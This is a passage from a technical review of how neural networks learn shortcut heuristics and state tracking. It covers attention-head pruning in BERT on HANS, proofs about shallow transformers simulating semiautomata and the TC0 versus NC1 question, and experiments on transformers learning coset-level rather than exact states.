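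In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking in a simple non-transformer network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The network received 40 values of +1 or −1 and had to give the product of three of them, without being told which three. Its predictions depended on a large share of the neurons before it generalised, but afterwards six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce its predictions. The weights of these neurons had grown rapidly while most of the others shrank, which looks like one subnetwork replacing another.

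Bhaskar and colleagues favour the second explanation for BERT. On this account, the network first learns a core of attention heads that compute simple features such as word overlap. It then learns further heads that use the core's output to do something more sophisticated. Three findings support this.

First, nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including those that failed on HANS. The same nine appeared when the researchers pruned a copy of BERT saved just before its HANS scores began to rise. Four of the nine attend mainly to words that occur in both sentences. Several of the others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the sentences.

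Sharing alone is fairly weak evidence, because any head that is important for MNLI would tend to survive every pruning. A shared core can also consist of general-purpose components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components shared by the subnetworks for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared subnetworks for copying in Pythia models and found that the copying heads were concentrated in the shared part. So a shared core can contain the mechanism of interest, but researchers have to check what its heads do.

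The second finding concerns effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3% of the full network's. On MNLI, it stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning. On HANS, it rose steeply as the network began to generalise, whereas it fell in Merrill and colleagues' grokking experiment. Some increase was to be expected, since a small subnetwork can easily match a network that answers "entailment" to nearly everything. Merrill and colleagues also measured size differently, requiring identical predictions rather than similar accuracy. Even so, the rise on HANS doesn't match the fall that the competing-subnetworks account predicts.

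The third finding is the strongest. If the core heads merely pushed BERT towards "entailment", removing them should improve its answers on misleading pairs. Usually it made them worse:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% |
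| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% |
| All three of these | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% |

Removing three heads almost eliminated BERT's ability to handle swaps but lowered its MNLI score by only 2.9 points, so it did not simply break the network. But the core is not uniform. Removing head 10 in layer 10 improved performance on "if" sentences by 8 points, as expected if that head pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

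If this account is right, a BERT that handles swaps correctly still relies on finding repeated words. This is plausible, because noticing that "doctor" and "lawyer" have changed places requires finding both words in both sentences and then comparing their roles. A BERT that fails may find the words without comparing their roles. The heuristic would then be an incomplete version of the better procedure, with no sharp line between using a heuristic and being competent. Different later heads could also handle different kinds of sentence, which would help explain why BERT's HANS results are so uneven. But Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace what the later heads compute, so it is unclear how close these heads come to grammatical analysis.

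The results for other models are mixed. RoBERTa had 11 shared heads, and its effective size also grew as it generalised, though removing single heads did less damage. GPT-2 fits the pattern less well. Its sparser subnetworks did better on the "if" sentences on average, and removing some of its shared heads helped while removing others hurt. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned heuristics for answering "contradiction". They warn that models with seven billion or more parameters might generalise differently.

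### Can pruning remove the heuristic?

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that removing the core heads cannot make BERT more robust. Other pruning studies seem to contradict this. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) reports that removing certain weights reduces shortcut behaviour in three language tasks. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) reports that subnetworks left after removing 20–70% of a fine-tuned BERT scored nearly 100% on HANS and close to the full BERT on MNLI.

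These results show that good subnetworks exist, but they don't show that BERT was using one. *A Win-win Deal* also found subnetworks with very high HANS scores in a BERT that had never been fine-tuned on MNLI, so choosing which parts to keep is evidently a powerful kind of training. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced the risk of pruning creating the behavior by removing only whole components and rewarding subnetworks for copying the full network.

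Structured pruning can reduce reliance on a shortcut if it is designed to do so. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) pruned image classifiers without changing the remaining weights. Their method gives extra weight to training examples on which the shortcut fails, and penalises subnetworks whose internal vectors reveal the misleading feature. The resulting subnetworks relied less on that feature. This need not conflict with the BERT results, because images can often be classified without using a misleading background at all, whereas detecting repeated words is useful for comparing two sentences.

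### Competition between strategies that share parts

Recent work on small transformers suggests that both explanations can be partly right. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences. Each sequence showed two labeled handwritten characters, then another example of one of them for the network to label. The network could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label. It could also copy the label in the sequence that it had learned to associate with that character during training.

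To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels so that the strategies gave different answers. The network mostly used matching at first and later switched to remembering, so the strategies competed. Yet both used the same second-layer heads to copy the label, and the switch came from changes in the first layer. Matching also needed the slow development of remembering in order to emerge quickly. Strategies that share heads in BERT could therefore still compete over how the rest of the network uses those heads.

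Competition between mechanisms may also help explain why random seeds matter so much. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), small transformers trained near the point where they switch from memorising to generalising nearly always ended up clearly doing one or the other, depending on the seed. Slowing the learning of only the generalising part moved the switching point. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined a three-layer transformer that could build the same copying mechanism in three ways. Two of these shared a component and helped each other develop during training, while the third competed with both because it needed the same layers for different jobs. The starting weights affected which one the model learned, but the result was hard to predict from them.

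## Proofs: shallow transformers can replace step-by-step simulation

A proof can establish which procedures a network of a given depth can carry out before anyone trains one. Following a process step by step takes a layer for every step. As Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), information in a transformer flows only upward through the layers, so if each state depends on the one before it, each must be computed in a higher layer than the last. Yet Liu and colleagues proved that transformers with far fewer layers than steps can compute exactly the same states.

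### The simulation task

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the symbol at step *t*, and q_t is the state after that step. The lamp with the button is a semiautomaton with two states and two symbols, "press" and "don't press". A Rubik's Cube is one too, with the face turns as symbols and a vast number of states. To simulate a semiautomaton at length *T*, a network must take in *T* symbols and output all *T* resulting states from a given starting state.

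A transformer with *T* layers can do this by carrying out one transition per layer. A parallel shortcut must do it in *o(T)* layers.

Low depth alone is too weak a condition for a shortcut, because a wide enough network can store the answer to every input. With two symbols, there are 2^T possible inputs, or about 10^30 for a sequence of 100. A less extreme method is to cut the sequence into √T blocks of √T symbols and have each layer look up the effect of one block. For 100 symbols, this takes ten layers, each with a feasible table of 1,024 blocks, but for 10,000 symbols it takes 100 layers, each with a table of 2^100 blocks. Both methods have depth *o(T)*, but neither uses how the semiautomaton works. Liu and colleagues rule out both by looking only for shortcuts of polynomial width.

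### Parity: counting instead of toggling

The lamp is an example of parity, where the state starts at 0, a 1 flips it, and a 0 leaves it alone. On the input 1 0 1 1, toggling and counting go as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toggling: new state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting: ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Counting: remainder after dividing by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

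Toggling must finish step 3 before starting step 4, but a network can compute all four counts at once. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position up to the current one outputs the average of the bits, which is 3/4 at the fourth position. Since the network also has the position as input, it can recover the count of 3, and the feed-forward network can then convert 3 to its parity, 1, all within one layer.

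The feed-forward network has to give the right remainder for every count from 0 to *T*. With ordinary units, its width must grow in proportion to *T*, because the remainder switches between 0 and 1 each time the count goes up by one. Units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would remove the need for this extra width.

The two procedures also differ in their intermediate results. The numbers 2 and 3 appear in the counting rows but not in the toggling row, so researchers can look for them inside a trained network.

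### Eight moves in three rounds

Counting works for the lamp because the order of the presses doesn't matter, but order often does matter in other problems. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups in a row. Move L swaps the left and middle cups, and move R swaps the middle and right ones. If the ball starts in position 1, L followed by R takes it to position 3, while R followed by L takes it only to position 2.

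The way round this is to work out what the moves do before asking where the ball is. Write 312 for the move that takes a ball from position 1 to 3, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 2. In this notation, L is 213 and R is 132. Take the eight moves L R L R L L R L, and combine neighbours:

- **Round 1:** L R gives 312, L R gives 312, L L gives 123 (no change), and R L gives 231.
- **Round 2:** 312 followed by 312 gives 231, and 123 followed by 231 gives 231.
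- **Round 3:** 231 followed by 231 gives 312.

A ball that starts in position 1 therefore ends in position 3. Following it move by move gives positions 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the answers agree. Pairing works because composition is associative, which means that grouping the moves differently doesn't change the result as long as they stay in order. Each round doubles the number of moves each entry covers, so 1,024 moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

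This gives the final state, but simulation requires the state after every move, so every position can do its own merging. After one round, each position holds the combined effect of the last two moves, after two rounds the last four, and after three the last eight. Each round needs an attention head that looks at a single earlier position, which is one place back in the first round, two in the second, and four in the third. Places before the start are filled with moves that do nothing.

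Liu and colleagues use this idea to prove their first theorem, that transformers can simulate every semiautomaton with *n* states at depth *O(log T)*, with attention width *O(n)* and feed-forward width *O(n²)*. The width depends on *n* because each intermediate result in the three rounds records where the ball would go from every possible starting position, rather than the ball's actual position.

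*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others for combining *k* reversible moves. A recurrent network can combine them in *k* steps, and a network with many layers can combine neighbours in about log *k* layers. The two-layer networks that the paper analyses, which have no attention, combine all the moves at once and need on the order of 2^k hidden units to learn the task perfectly, so a lack of depth can require exponentially more units. This doesn't conflict with the one-layer solution for parity, because the proof covers networks whose units respond as a polynomial of degree *k*.

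### Constant depth from counters and memories

A transformer can compute parity with one layer, and the second theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that it can also simulate a large class of other machines with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The proof relies on the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that every finite semiautomaton breaks down into simple components, much as every whole number breaks down into primes.

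One kind of component is a modular counter, which counts up to some number and starts again at zero, like the lamp with its two states or a clock with twelve. Another is a resettable memory, which has the symbols "set to 1", "set to 2" and "leave alone". Its state is the value set most recently, so an attention head can find it by attending to the last symbol other than "leave alone". A single transformer layer can simulate either component. The components form a cascade, in which each receives the original input and the states of the components before it.

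For example, a walker on a ring of five places, numbered 0 to 4, can advance one place or reverse direction. Starting at 0 and facing the higher numbers, the walker advances twice, reverses, and advances three times. The places after each move are 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 4. The order of the moves matters, but two counters are enough to find the final place. The first counts reversals modulo 2, which gives the direction at every step. The second adds 1 for each step up and subtracts 1 for each step down, giving 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is place 4 on the ring. This takes two stages however many moves there are. The three cups can also be tracked with two counters, one for whether the number of swaps is odd and one for how far the cups have rotated.

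The remaining kind of component comes from groups that no set of counters can reproduce. A group here is a set of moves that includes every combination of those moves and a way to undo each one. A semiautomaton is *solvable* if all the groups within it break down into modular counters. The moves of a Rubik's Cube, for example, form a non-solvable group. The term comes from the algebra of polynomial equations and doesn't refer to difficulty.

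According to the theorem, transformers can simulate any solvable semiautomaton with *n* states at depth *O(n² log n)*, which does not depend on the sequence length *T*. This constant depth can still be large. For ten states, *n²* log₂ *n* is about 332, while the logarithmic solution, which combines moves in pairs, would need that many rounds only for a sequence of 2^332 moves. The comparison is rough because the notation omits constant factors and the bound covers the worst case, but for many machines the logarithmic solution is probably shallower at any realistic length. The feed-forward width bound grows even faster with *n*, since part of it is *n* raised to a power of order 2^n.

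### A line with walls in two layers

Some machines do much better than this general bound. Imagine a walker on a line of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, who steps left or right but stays put if a wall is in the way. Adding the number of right steps to the starting cell and subtracting the number of left steps can give the wrong final cell, because steps into a wall have no effect, and whether a step hits a wall depends on where the walker is at the time.

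The third theorem shows that two layers are enough for lines of any length *n*. In its proof, the network finds the walker's most recent contact with a wall and counts from there. It can find this contact from a running total that ignores the walls. Suppose the walker starts in cell 1 of a three-cell line and steps right, right, right and left. The total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, while the walker's actual cells are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2. The total has risen by three, the full distance between the walls, so the walker must have been at the right wall when the total peaked. The total is now one below its peak, so the walker has moved one cell back from the wall, to cell 2. On a longer sequence, the network looks back only until the total has covered the distance between the walls. The later of the total's highest and lowest points in that stretch marks the most recent contact.

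The depth-2 result requires max-pooling, an operation that picks the largest of several values, which a standard transformer does not have. Without it, Liu and colleagues' construction needs either a feed-forward width exponential in the number of cells or a depth of *O(log n)*. In either case, the depth doesn't depend on *T*.

### Five cups and the limit on constant depth

Constant depth probably stops being enough at five cups, because their rearrangements, unlike those of four cups, do not break down into counters. By the fourth theorem, no transformer with constant depth, width polynomial in *T* and numbers of *O(log T)* bits can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton once *T* is large enough, unless TC0 = NC1.

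TC0 and NC1 are classes of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. In both, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length *T*. An NC1 circuit has depth *O(log T)*, and each of its AND, OR and NOT gates has a small fixed number of inputs. A TC0 circuit has constant depth, but its gates can take any number of inputs, and it can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody has proved whether the reverse is true.

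A constant-depth transformer can compute only what a TC0 circuit can, because a few levels of majority gates can compute an attention head's sums, provided the numbers have only *O(log T)* bits. Even the lamp example needs majority gates, because it requires computing parity, which constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot do with only AND, OR and NOT gates.

The connection with five cups comes from David Barrington, who showed in 1986 how to turn any NC1 circuit into a series of rearrangements of five objects. The series is only polynomially long, and its overall effect gives the circuit's output. The main trick is to build an AND gate by doing *x*, doing *y*, undoing *x*, and then undoing *y*. These moves cancel out if either *x* or *y* does nothing, but leave some effect if both do something and their order matters.

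For a circuit with many levels, we repeat this trick at each level, using the leftover effects from one level as *x* and *y* in the next. With three cups, this fails at the second level because the leftover effects only rotate the cups, and the order of two rotations doesn't matter. With five cups, we can choose moves that make the trick work at every level. So if a constant-depth transformer could track five cups over sequences of any length, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

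A non-solvable semiautomaton can have as few as five states, so Liu and colleagues' remark that the smallest has 60 is misleading. Sixty is the size of the group A5, which contains the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A semiautomaton needs 60 states to store the whole arrangement, but only five to track the position of one object under the same moves. The five-state version is no easier to simulate in constant depth, because five copies run in parallel, one for each starting position, give the whole arrangement. Every semiautomaton with four states or fewer is solvable.

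### Whether TC0 = NC1 is still open

Most experts expect the two classes to differ, but the question still seems to be open in early December 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes proving strong limits on general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. No such limit is known for any explicit problem beyond a small constant depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) lists the difference between the classes as its one unproved assumption, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) also treats it as an assumption.

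Old problems can now be solved quickly, so recent AI proofs could also bear on whether TC0 equals NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's list of theory results from OpenAI's October release, includes no title about TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, as Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). This famous separation concerns arithmetic circuits that compute polynomials, and does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

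If the classes differ, the fourth theorem rules out perfect simulation, but a constant-depth network might still be right on almost every sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* makes this much less likely. It shows that, under the same assumption, constant-depth threshold circuits of a given polynomial size can do only barely better than guessing on random sequences of moves from A5, for infinitely many sequence lengths.

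This is partly because anyone can disguise a particular sequence as a random one. They insert a random move and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, then merge every original move with the random ones beside it. The total effect stays the same, but the individual moves now look random, so a circuit can't do well on random sequences and fail only on a few special ones. By contrast, random sums hardly ever revealed the Neural GPU's trouble with long carries. For five cups, random tests of a constant-depth network should reveal the failure at some lengths, though the theory gives no estimate of how long those sequences have to be.

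### One network for every length

The four theorems allow a different network for each *T*, and in some of them the feed-forward blocks get wider as *T* grows. The size of the weights and the numerical precision can also increase. A real transformer has one set of weights and a fixed precision. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* examines what a single network can do at every length, using a hierarchy based on the Krohn-Rhodes components.

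Its levels correspond to what a computer program can do with variables. At the lowest level, a program can only set each variable once. At the next level, it can overwrite a variable with a new value, which requires resettable memory. Above that, it can update a variable from its own old value, as in "x = x + 5", which requires a counter if the values wrap around. At the top level, it can swap variables, and swapping among five or more variables is the five-cup problem.

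How far up a transformer gets depends on details that the older theorems mostly left aside:

| Idealised transformer | What one network can track at every length |
|---|---|
| Standard attention, fixed precision | Variables that never change after the first assignment |
| Standard attention, extra precision only while attention adds up values | Some problems with overwriting, but not all |
| Standard attention, precision growing with log *T* | At most the solvable problems; possibly fewer |
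| Attention that averages over the best-matching positions, precision growing with log *T* | Exactly the solvable problems |

The last two rows assume that TC0 ≠ NC1. The first row depends on how the hardware rounds and adds numbers, since the same kind of transformer can handle some cases of overwriting under ordinary left-to-right addition.

So the division between solvable and non-solvable machines still holds, but only for an idealised form of attention with increasing precision. The lamp also becomes harder. The one-layer solution needs a feed-forward network that grows with *T*, whereas the new paper's construction counts modulo any prime at every length with a block of eight layers. A standard transformer with fixed precision has no exact solution for the lamp that works at every length.

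Some recurrent designs don't have this problem. One version of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent layer for language models, can solve every finite state-tracking problem at fixed precision, because it carries a state from one token to the next. This result concerns what the design can represent, and a trained model may still fail to solve these problems.

Mozer and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that about log *n* layers are both necessary and sufficient to recognise regular languages (the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise) on strings of up to *n* symbols. The lower bound must apply to the class as a whole, because parity is a regular language and needs only a constant number of layers. They also cite a 2024 proof that one task of tracking entities through *n* changes requires log *n* + 1 layers.

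### What training might find

Some setting of a network's weights implements each of these solutions, but training may not find it. Mozer and colleagues note that the logarithmic proof shows that a solution can be constructed but leaves open whether a network can learn it. Similarly, the Krohn-Rhodes theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find one. Related problems are PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

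The training data must also be enough to distinguish the right machine from many other candidates. Even with five states and two symbols, there are 5^10 possible transition functions, or nearly ten million.

The theorems also do not predict which solution a network will learn. To track a lamp over a thousand moments, a network could update the lamp's state one moment at a time through a thousand layers, combine moves in ten rounds, or count the toggles in one layer. All three methods give the right state every time. A 12-layer network is too shallow for the first method, but it could use either of the others or a mixture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions follow incompatible schemes, and they do not claim that trained networks use any of them.

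The limit on five cups isn't much of a guide to networks of practical size either, because it applies only when *T* is large enough. 100 moves take seven rounds of pairing, so a 12-layer network may well have room for an exact solution at that length. Using ordinary training, Liu and colleagues produced networks of at most 16 layers that were more than 99% accurate on sequences of 100 symbols, even for non-solvable machines.

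## Training experiments: what transformers learn when they track a state

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata to see whether ordinary training finds the kind of shallow solutions they had proved possible. The tasks included the lamp, counters that wrap around, nested brackets, walkers on a line with walls, and rearrangements of four or five objects. Each network read random sequences of 100 symbols and had to give the state after every symbol. The networks had 1 to 16 layers, too few to give each step its own. They drew new sequences throughout training, and there were far too many possible sequences for a network to memorise.

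For each of the 19 tasks, at least one network got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. These figures come from the best of 20 runs, and the median run was often much worse:

| Task | States | Layers at which the best run first passed 99% | Median run at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of nine cells with walls | 9 | 2 | 100% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects (A5) | 60 | 7 | 77% |
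| Even rearrangements of four objects (A4) | 12 | 10 | 74% |
| All rearrangements of four objects (S4) | 24 | 13 | 91% |
| All rearrangements of five objects (S5) | 120 | 13 | 91% |

The theorems on depth only partly predict this order. A5 needed fewer layers than A4, even though A5 is non-solvable and contains A4, which is solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that naming one of 60 states after each move gives the network more to learn from than naming one of 12. A5 needed seven layers, which is also the number of rounds it takes to combine 100 moves in pairs. This is weak evidence that the network was pairing moves, because pairing would take seven rounds for A4 and S5 too.

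Training was unstable. Accuracy sometimes fell as training continued, and extra layers did not always help. On parity, the best two-layer run scored 99.8%, but the median run scored only 83%. On tracking three lamps at once, the best run scored 100% with 10 layers but 81% with 16.

The researchers didn't try to work out the procedure in every network, but they examined attention in a four-layer network that tracked a walker on a line. Some heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly, which is what a running total requires. Some in the last layer attended to the most recent contact with a wall and to nothing before it. These patterns match the proof's two-layer method well, but they are only suggestive, since a head can attend to a useful position without the later computation depending on it.

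### Parity and the rare counts

A transformer that scores above 99% at length 100 can still make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues found that many occurred on sequences with far more or far fewer ones than zeros. They trained networks on parity using sequences of 40 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, then varied the share of ones in the test sequences from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell as the share moved further from half. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, made no mistakes at any setting.

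These failures make sense if the transformer counts the ones and then converts the count to odd or even. About one training sequence in 3,000 contains more than 30 ones. In a test with 95% ones, the average count is 38, and fewer than one training sequence in a billion has a count that high. The network may have learned that 19 is odd and 20 is even without learning the answer for 38. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower on test sequences whose counts were rare in training.

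Toggling doesn't have this weakness. A network that updates the lamp after each symbol needs only four facts, one for each combination of the two states and two symbols, and all four come up constantly in training. Counting the ones instead requires a separate fact for every possible total. The network then depends on how many ones its training sequences happened to contain, so a partly learned parallel shortcut becomes a statistical one.

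The networks were less accurate on low counts than on high ones, which the simple version of this explanation doesn't predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks also linked counts with positions. In training, a count of three usually occurs near the beginning of a sequence, but in a test sequence with few ones it can occur near the end. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this suggestion.

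Longer sequences caused similar failures. Transformers trained at length 40 lost accuracy sharply beyond that length on both parity and nested brackets, while the LSTM stayed perfect up to length 128, the longest tested. The transformers failed partly because they had never been trained on the later positions. Random shifts during training covered those positions and improved accuracy, but didn't make it perfect.

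Position alone can also be a shortcut. In one task, the network had to recognise strings made of whole copies of "abab". If every training string alternates a and b, the answer is "yes" at every fourth position and "no" elsewhere, so a network can achieve perfect accuracy using only position. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on a mixture in which half the strings were random.

### The right class but the wrong state

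A network can also learn part of the state exactly and nothing about the rest. Suppose somebody shuffles four cups, and each move can be any of the 24 possible rearrangements. Each rearrangement amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. A network can count the odd moves to determine whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which narrows the 24 possible arrangements to 12. If it learns nothing else, it will predict the right arrangement one time in 12.

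The even arrangements and the odd arrangements are two classes, which mathematicians call *cosets*. If the classes themselves can be combined by a rule, such as "odd followed by odd is even", they form a *quotient*. A network that tracks only which class an arrangement belongs to has a quotient solution.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found such solutions in transformers trained on many different groups. One was A4, the group of even rearrangements of four cups. Four cups can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each even rearrangement cycles these three pairings by zero, one or two places. The 12 states therefore fall into three classes of four, and finding the class only requires adding these shifts modulo 3.

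At sequence positions 17 to 100, a four-layer transformer trained on A4 predicted a state in the right class 99.96% of the time, but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. It gave the four states in the right class almost equal probabilities. The same design scored 99.26% on a clock with eight states, so it could track that many states when addition was enough.

Other groups followed the same rule. Accuracy on the exact state is about the accuracy on the class divided by the number of states in a class:

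| Task | States | States per class | Predicted accuracy if the class is right | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a square | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| Rearrangements of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3), another group | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

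The prediction has no adjustable numbers, so this is a demanding test. A4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, and SL(2,3) and S4 both have 24 states, but the accuracies differ as predicted from the class sizes. A5 has no smaller classes of this kind, and at these positions the four-layer transformers scored no better than chance on it.

The accuracies alone can't show that a network has no further information about the state, so Zhang and Li trained linear probes on the internal vectors of the A4, SL(2,3) and S4 networks. The probes identified the state's class more than 99.9% of the time but did no better than chance at identifying the state within that class. A linear probe could still miss information encoded in a more complicated way.

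### What a network can know without the order of the moves

Sums don't depend on order, so a network that only adds up moves should give the same answer when the moves are shuffled. Zhang and Li tested this by reordering the moves before each position and measuring how much the network's output probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. Across 28 networks and seven groups, the average change beyond the early positions was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits.

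They also proved that, for sequences of at least three moves, an order-blind network can predict a property of the final state without error only if the property is the same for every state in a class. Two states belong to the same class if a series of *commutators* leads from one to the other. A commutator means doing *x*, doing *y*, undoing *x* and undoing *y*.

Doing *x* then *y* gives a result that differs from doing *y* then *x* by a commutator. An order-blind network receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Swapping neighbouring moves and varying the rest of the sequence can produce every such difference, so the network can't distinguish any two states that commutators connect. It can always find the class, because the class doesn't depend on the order of the moves.

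A second theorem concerns the best guess about the exact state. Let *f* be the number of states in a class, and let *C_t* be the highest accuracy that any order-blind network could reach after *t* random moves, each equally likely to be any member of a finite group. Then:

0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3)/2^(t+1))

*C_t* never rises as *t* grows, and it approaches 1/*f*. For a group in which order matters, it stays slightly above 1/*f* because some collections of moves produce the same result in any order, as when every move is "do nothing". For A4 at position 17, the formula gives a limit below 25.7%, and Zhang and Li's numerical estimate is about 25.02%. The network's 24.98% was therefore about as good as a network that ignores order could do.

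The networks did use order at the start of a sequence, however. One transformer trained on S4 for five million updates was at least 75% accurate at each of the first nine positions, whereas a network that ignored order could get only about 12% right at the eighth. Beyond the first nine positions, this transformer could predict little more than whether the arrangement was even or odd, despite the long training.

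It's not clear why training stalls there. Zhang and Li found that examples from the same class push the weights in directions that mostly cancel out. That would make the exact state hard to learn, but when the researchers changed the training signal, the networks did not track the exact state any further into the sequence.

Some transformers learned finer classes that depend on the order of the moves. In one run where every move was an odd permutation of four objects, the network tracked six classes of four states instead of two classes of 12. Its accuracy on these classes was nearly perfect up to position 20 and fell to 72% by position 100.

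### Classes that recurrent networks pass through

Recurrent networks usually got closer to learning the exact state than transformers of the same size did. Zhang and Li trained 36 recurrent networks on A4, S4 and the symmetries of a square, and all 36 learned the exact state. During training, some learned classes that the standard transformers never showed.

For example, a network could track just one cup in a row of five. If the cup is in position 2 and the next move takes position 2 to position 4, the network can update its answer without tracking the other cups. But it can't combine results for two halves of a sequence this way. If the first half takes the cup from position 1 to position 3, the cup's final position depends on where the second half takes position 3, and the network has only tracked where that half takes position 1. Classes based on where a single cup ends up therefore work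 for step-by-step updating but do not form a quotient.

One LSTM trained on all rearrangements of five objects went through exactly this stage, with five classes of 24 states. Three LSTMs and three GRUs (a simpler recurrent design) trained on A5, the even rearrangements, all went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of only two objects. That left three possible arrangements, so their accuracy was about a third. All six later came close to exact tracking, though one then lost it. Replacing parts of the networks' internal state confirmed that later predictions depended on these classes.

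By contrast, five transformers trained on S5 showed no such stage at any of 7,430 checks during training. This is a useful clue about the procedure a network uses, because it depends on the kind of partial knowledge the network has rather than its final score. But architecture does not strictly determine whether the stage appears. The GRUs on A5 learned very little at a higher learning rate. A transformer that Zhang and Li modified to feed its last layer's output back into the next position did pass through a step-by-step stage, and did so again when they restarted it with the same seed, but not with two other seeds.

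### Reconciling the two studies

Liu and colleagues report almost perfect tracking of A4, and Zhang and Li report 25%. Much of the difference comes from which runs they report and how many layers their networks have. Liu and colleagues highlight the best of 20 runs, while Zhang and Li use a few seeds and report results for all of them. Liu and colleagues' best A4 network also needed ten layers to pass 99%, and most of Zhang and Li's networks had four.

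The two studies also averaged accuracy over different positions. Liu and colleagues included all 100, even the easy early ones, whereas Zhang and Li left out the first 16. The median four-layer A4 network in the earlier study scored 45%, which is what a network would score if it tracked the exact state for 27 positions and only the class after that. The average can't show whether this happened, but the two studies may disagree less about shallow networks than their headline figures suggest.

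Depth is only part of the explanation. Zhang and Li trained 36 networks at each of three depths on S5. Of these 108 networks, 89 tracked only whether the arrangement was even or odd, and the other 19 did not fit any set of classes. A third of the networks had 12 layers, the depth at which the median S5 network in the earlier study scored 91%. But the earlier networks were twice as wide, and their sequences used only eight of the 120 possible moves.

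What the transformer learns depends on both the set of moves and the training recipe. Zhang and Li used the earlier training recipe for the symmetries of a square. All three runs learned the exact state when the only moves were a quarter-turn and a flip, but when any of the eight symmetries could be a move, none of 12 runs did, across four versions of the network. With Zhang and Li's own settings, the two-move task also ended in a quotient solution.

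With only those two moves, there is another parallel shortcut. Three facts determine the square's state: whether the number of quarter-turns is odd, whether the number of flips is odd, and whether the number of flips at even-numbered positions is odd. The third fact distinguishes a turn followed by a flip from a flip followed by a turn, which leave the square in different states. A network can therefore track the square perfectly by counting, without learning how to combine two arbitrary symmetries. Perfect accuracy with a few moves is weaker evidence of general tracking than it appears, although this comparison covers only the square and doesn't show what the earlier networks did with five objects.

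Other transformers used order in a way that odd and even counts can't explain. Zhang and Li gave them a task with three running numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The move *a* adds 1 to *x*, while *b* adds 1 to *y* and adds the current *x* to *z*. Four *a*'s followed by four *b*'s make *z* equal to 16, but the reverse order leaves it at 0. Two other moves undo *a* and *b*. Three transformers with four layers each got all three numbers right about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100. Transformers can therefore learn order-sensitive states, but whether they do depends on the task and the training.

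### Writing the states down

A transformer can avoid tracking every state in one pass by writing out each state before it reads the next input symbol. Liu and colleagues tried this with parity and nested brackets, placing the states between the input symbols. On its own, this did not improve length generalisation. The network could still use the same parallel shortcut without relying on the written states.

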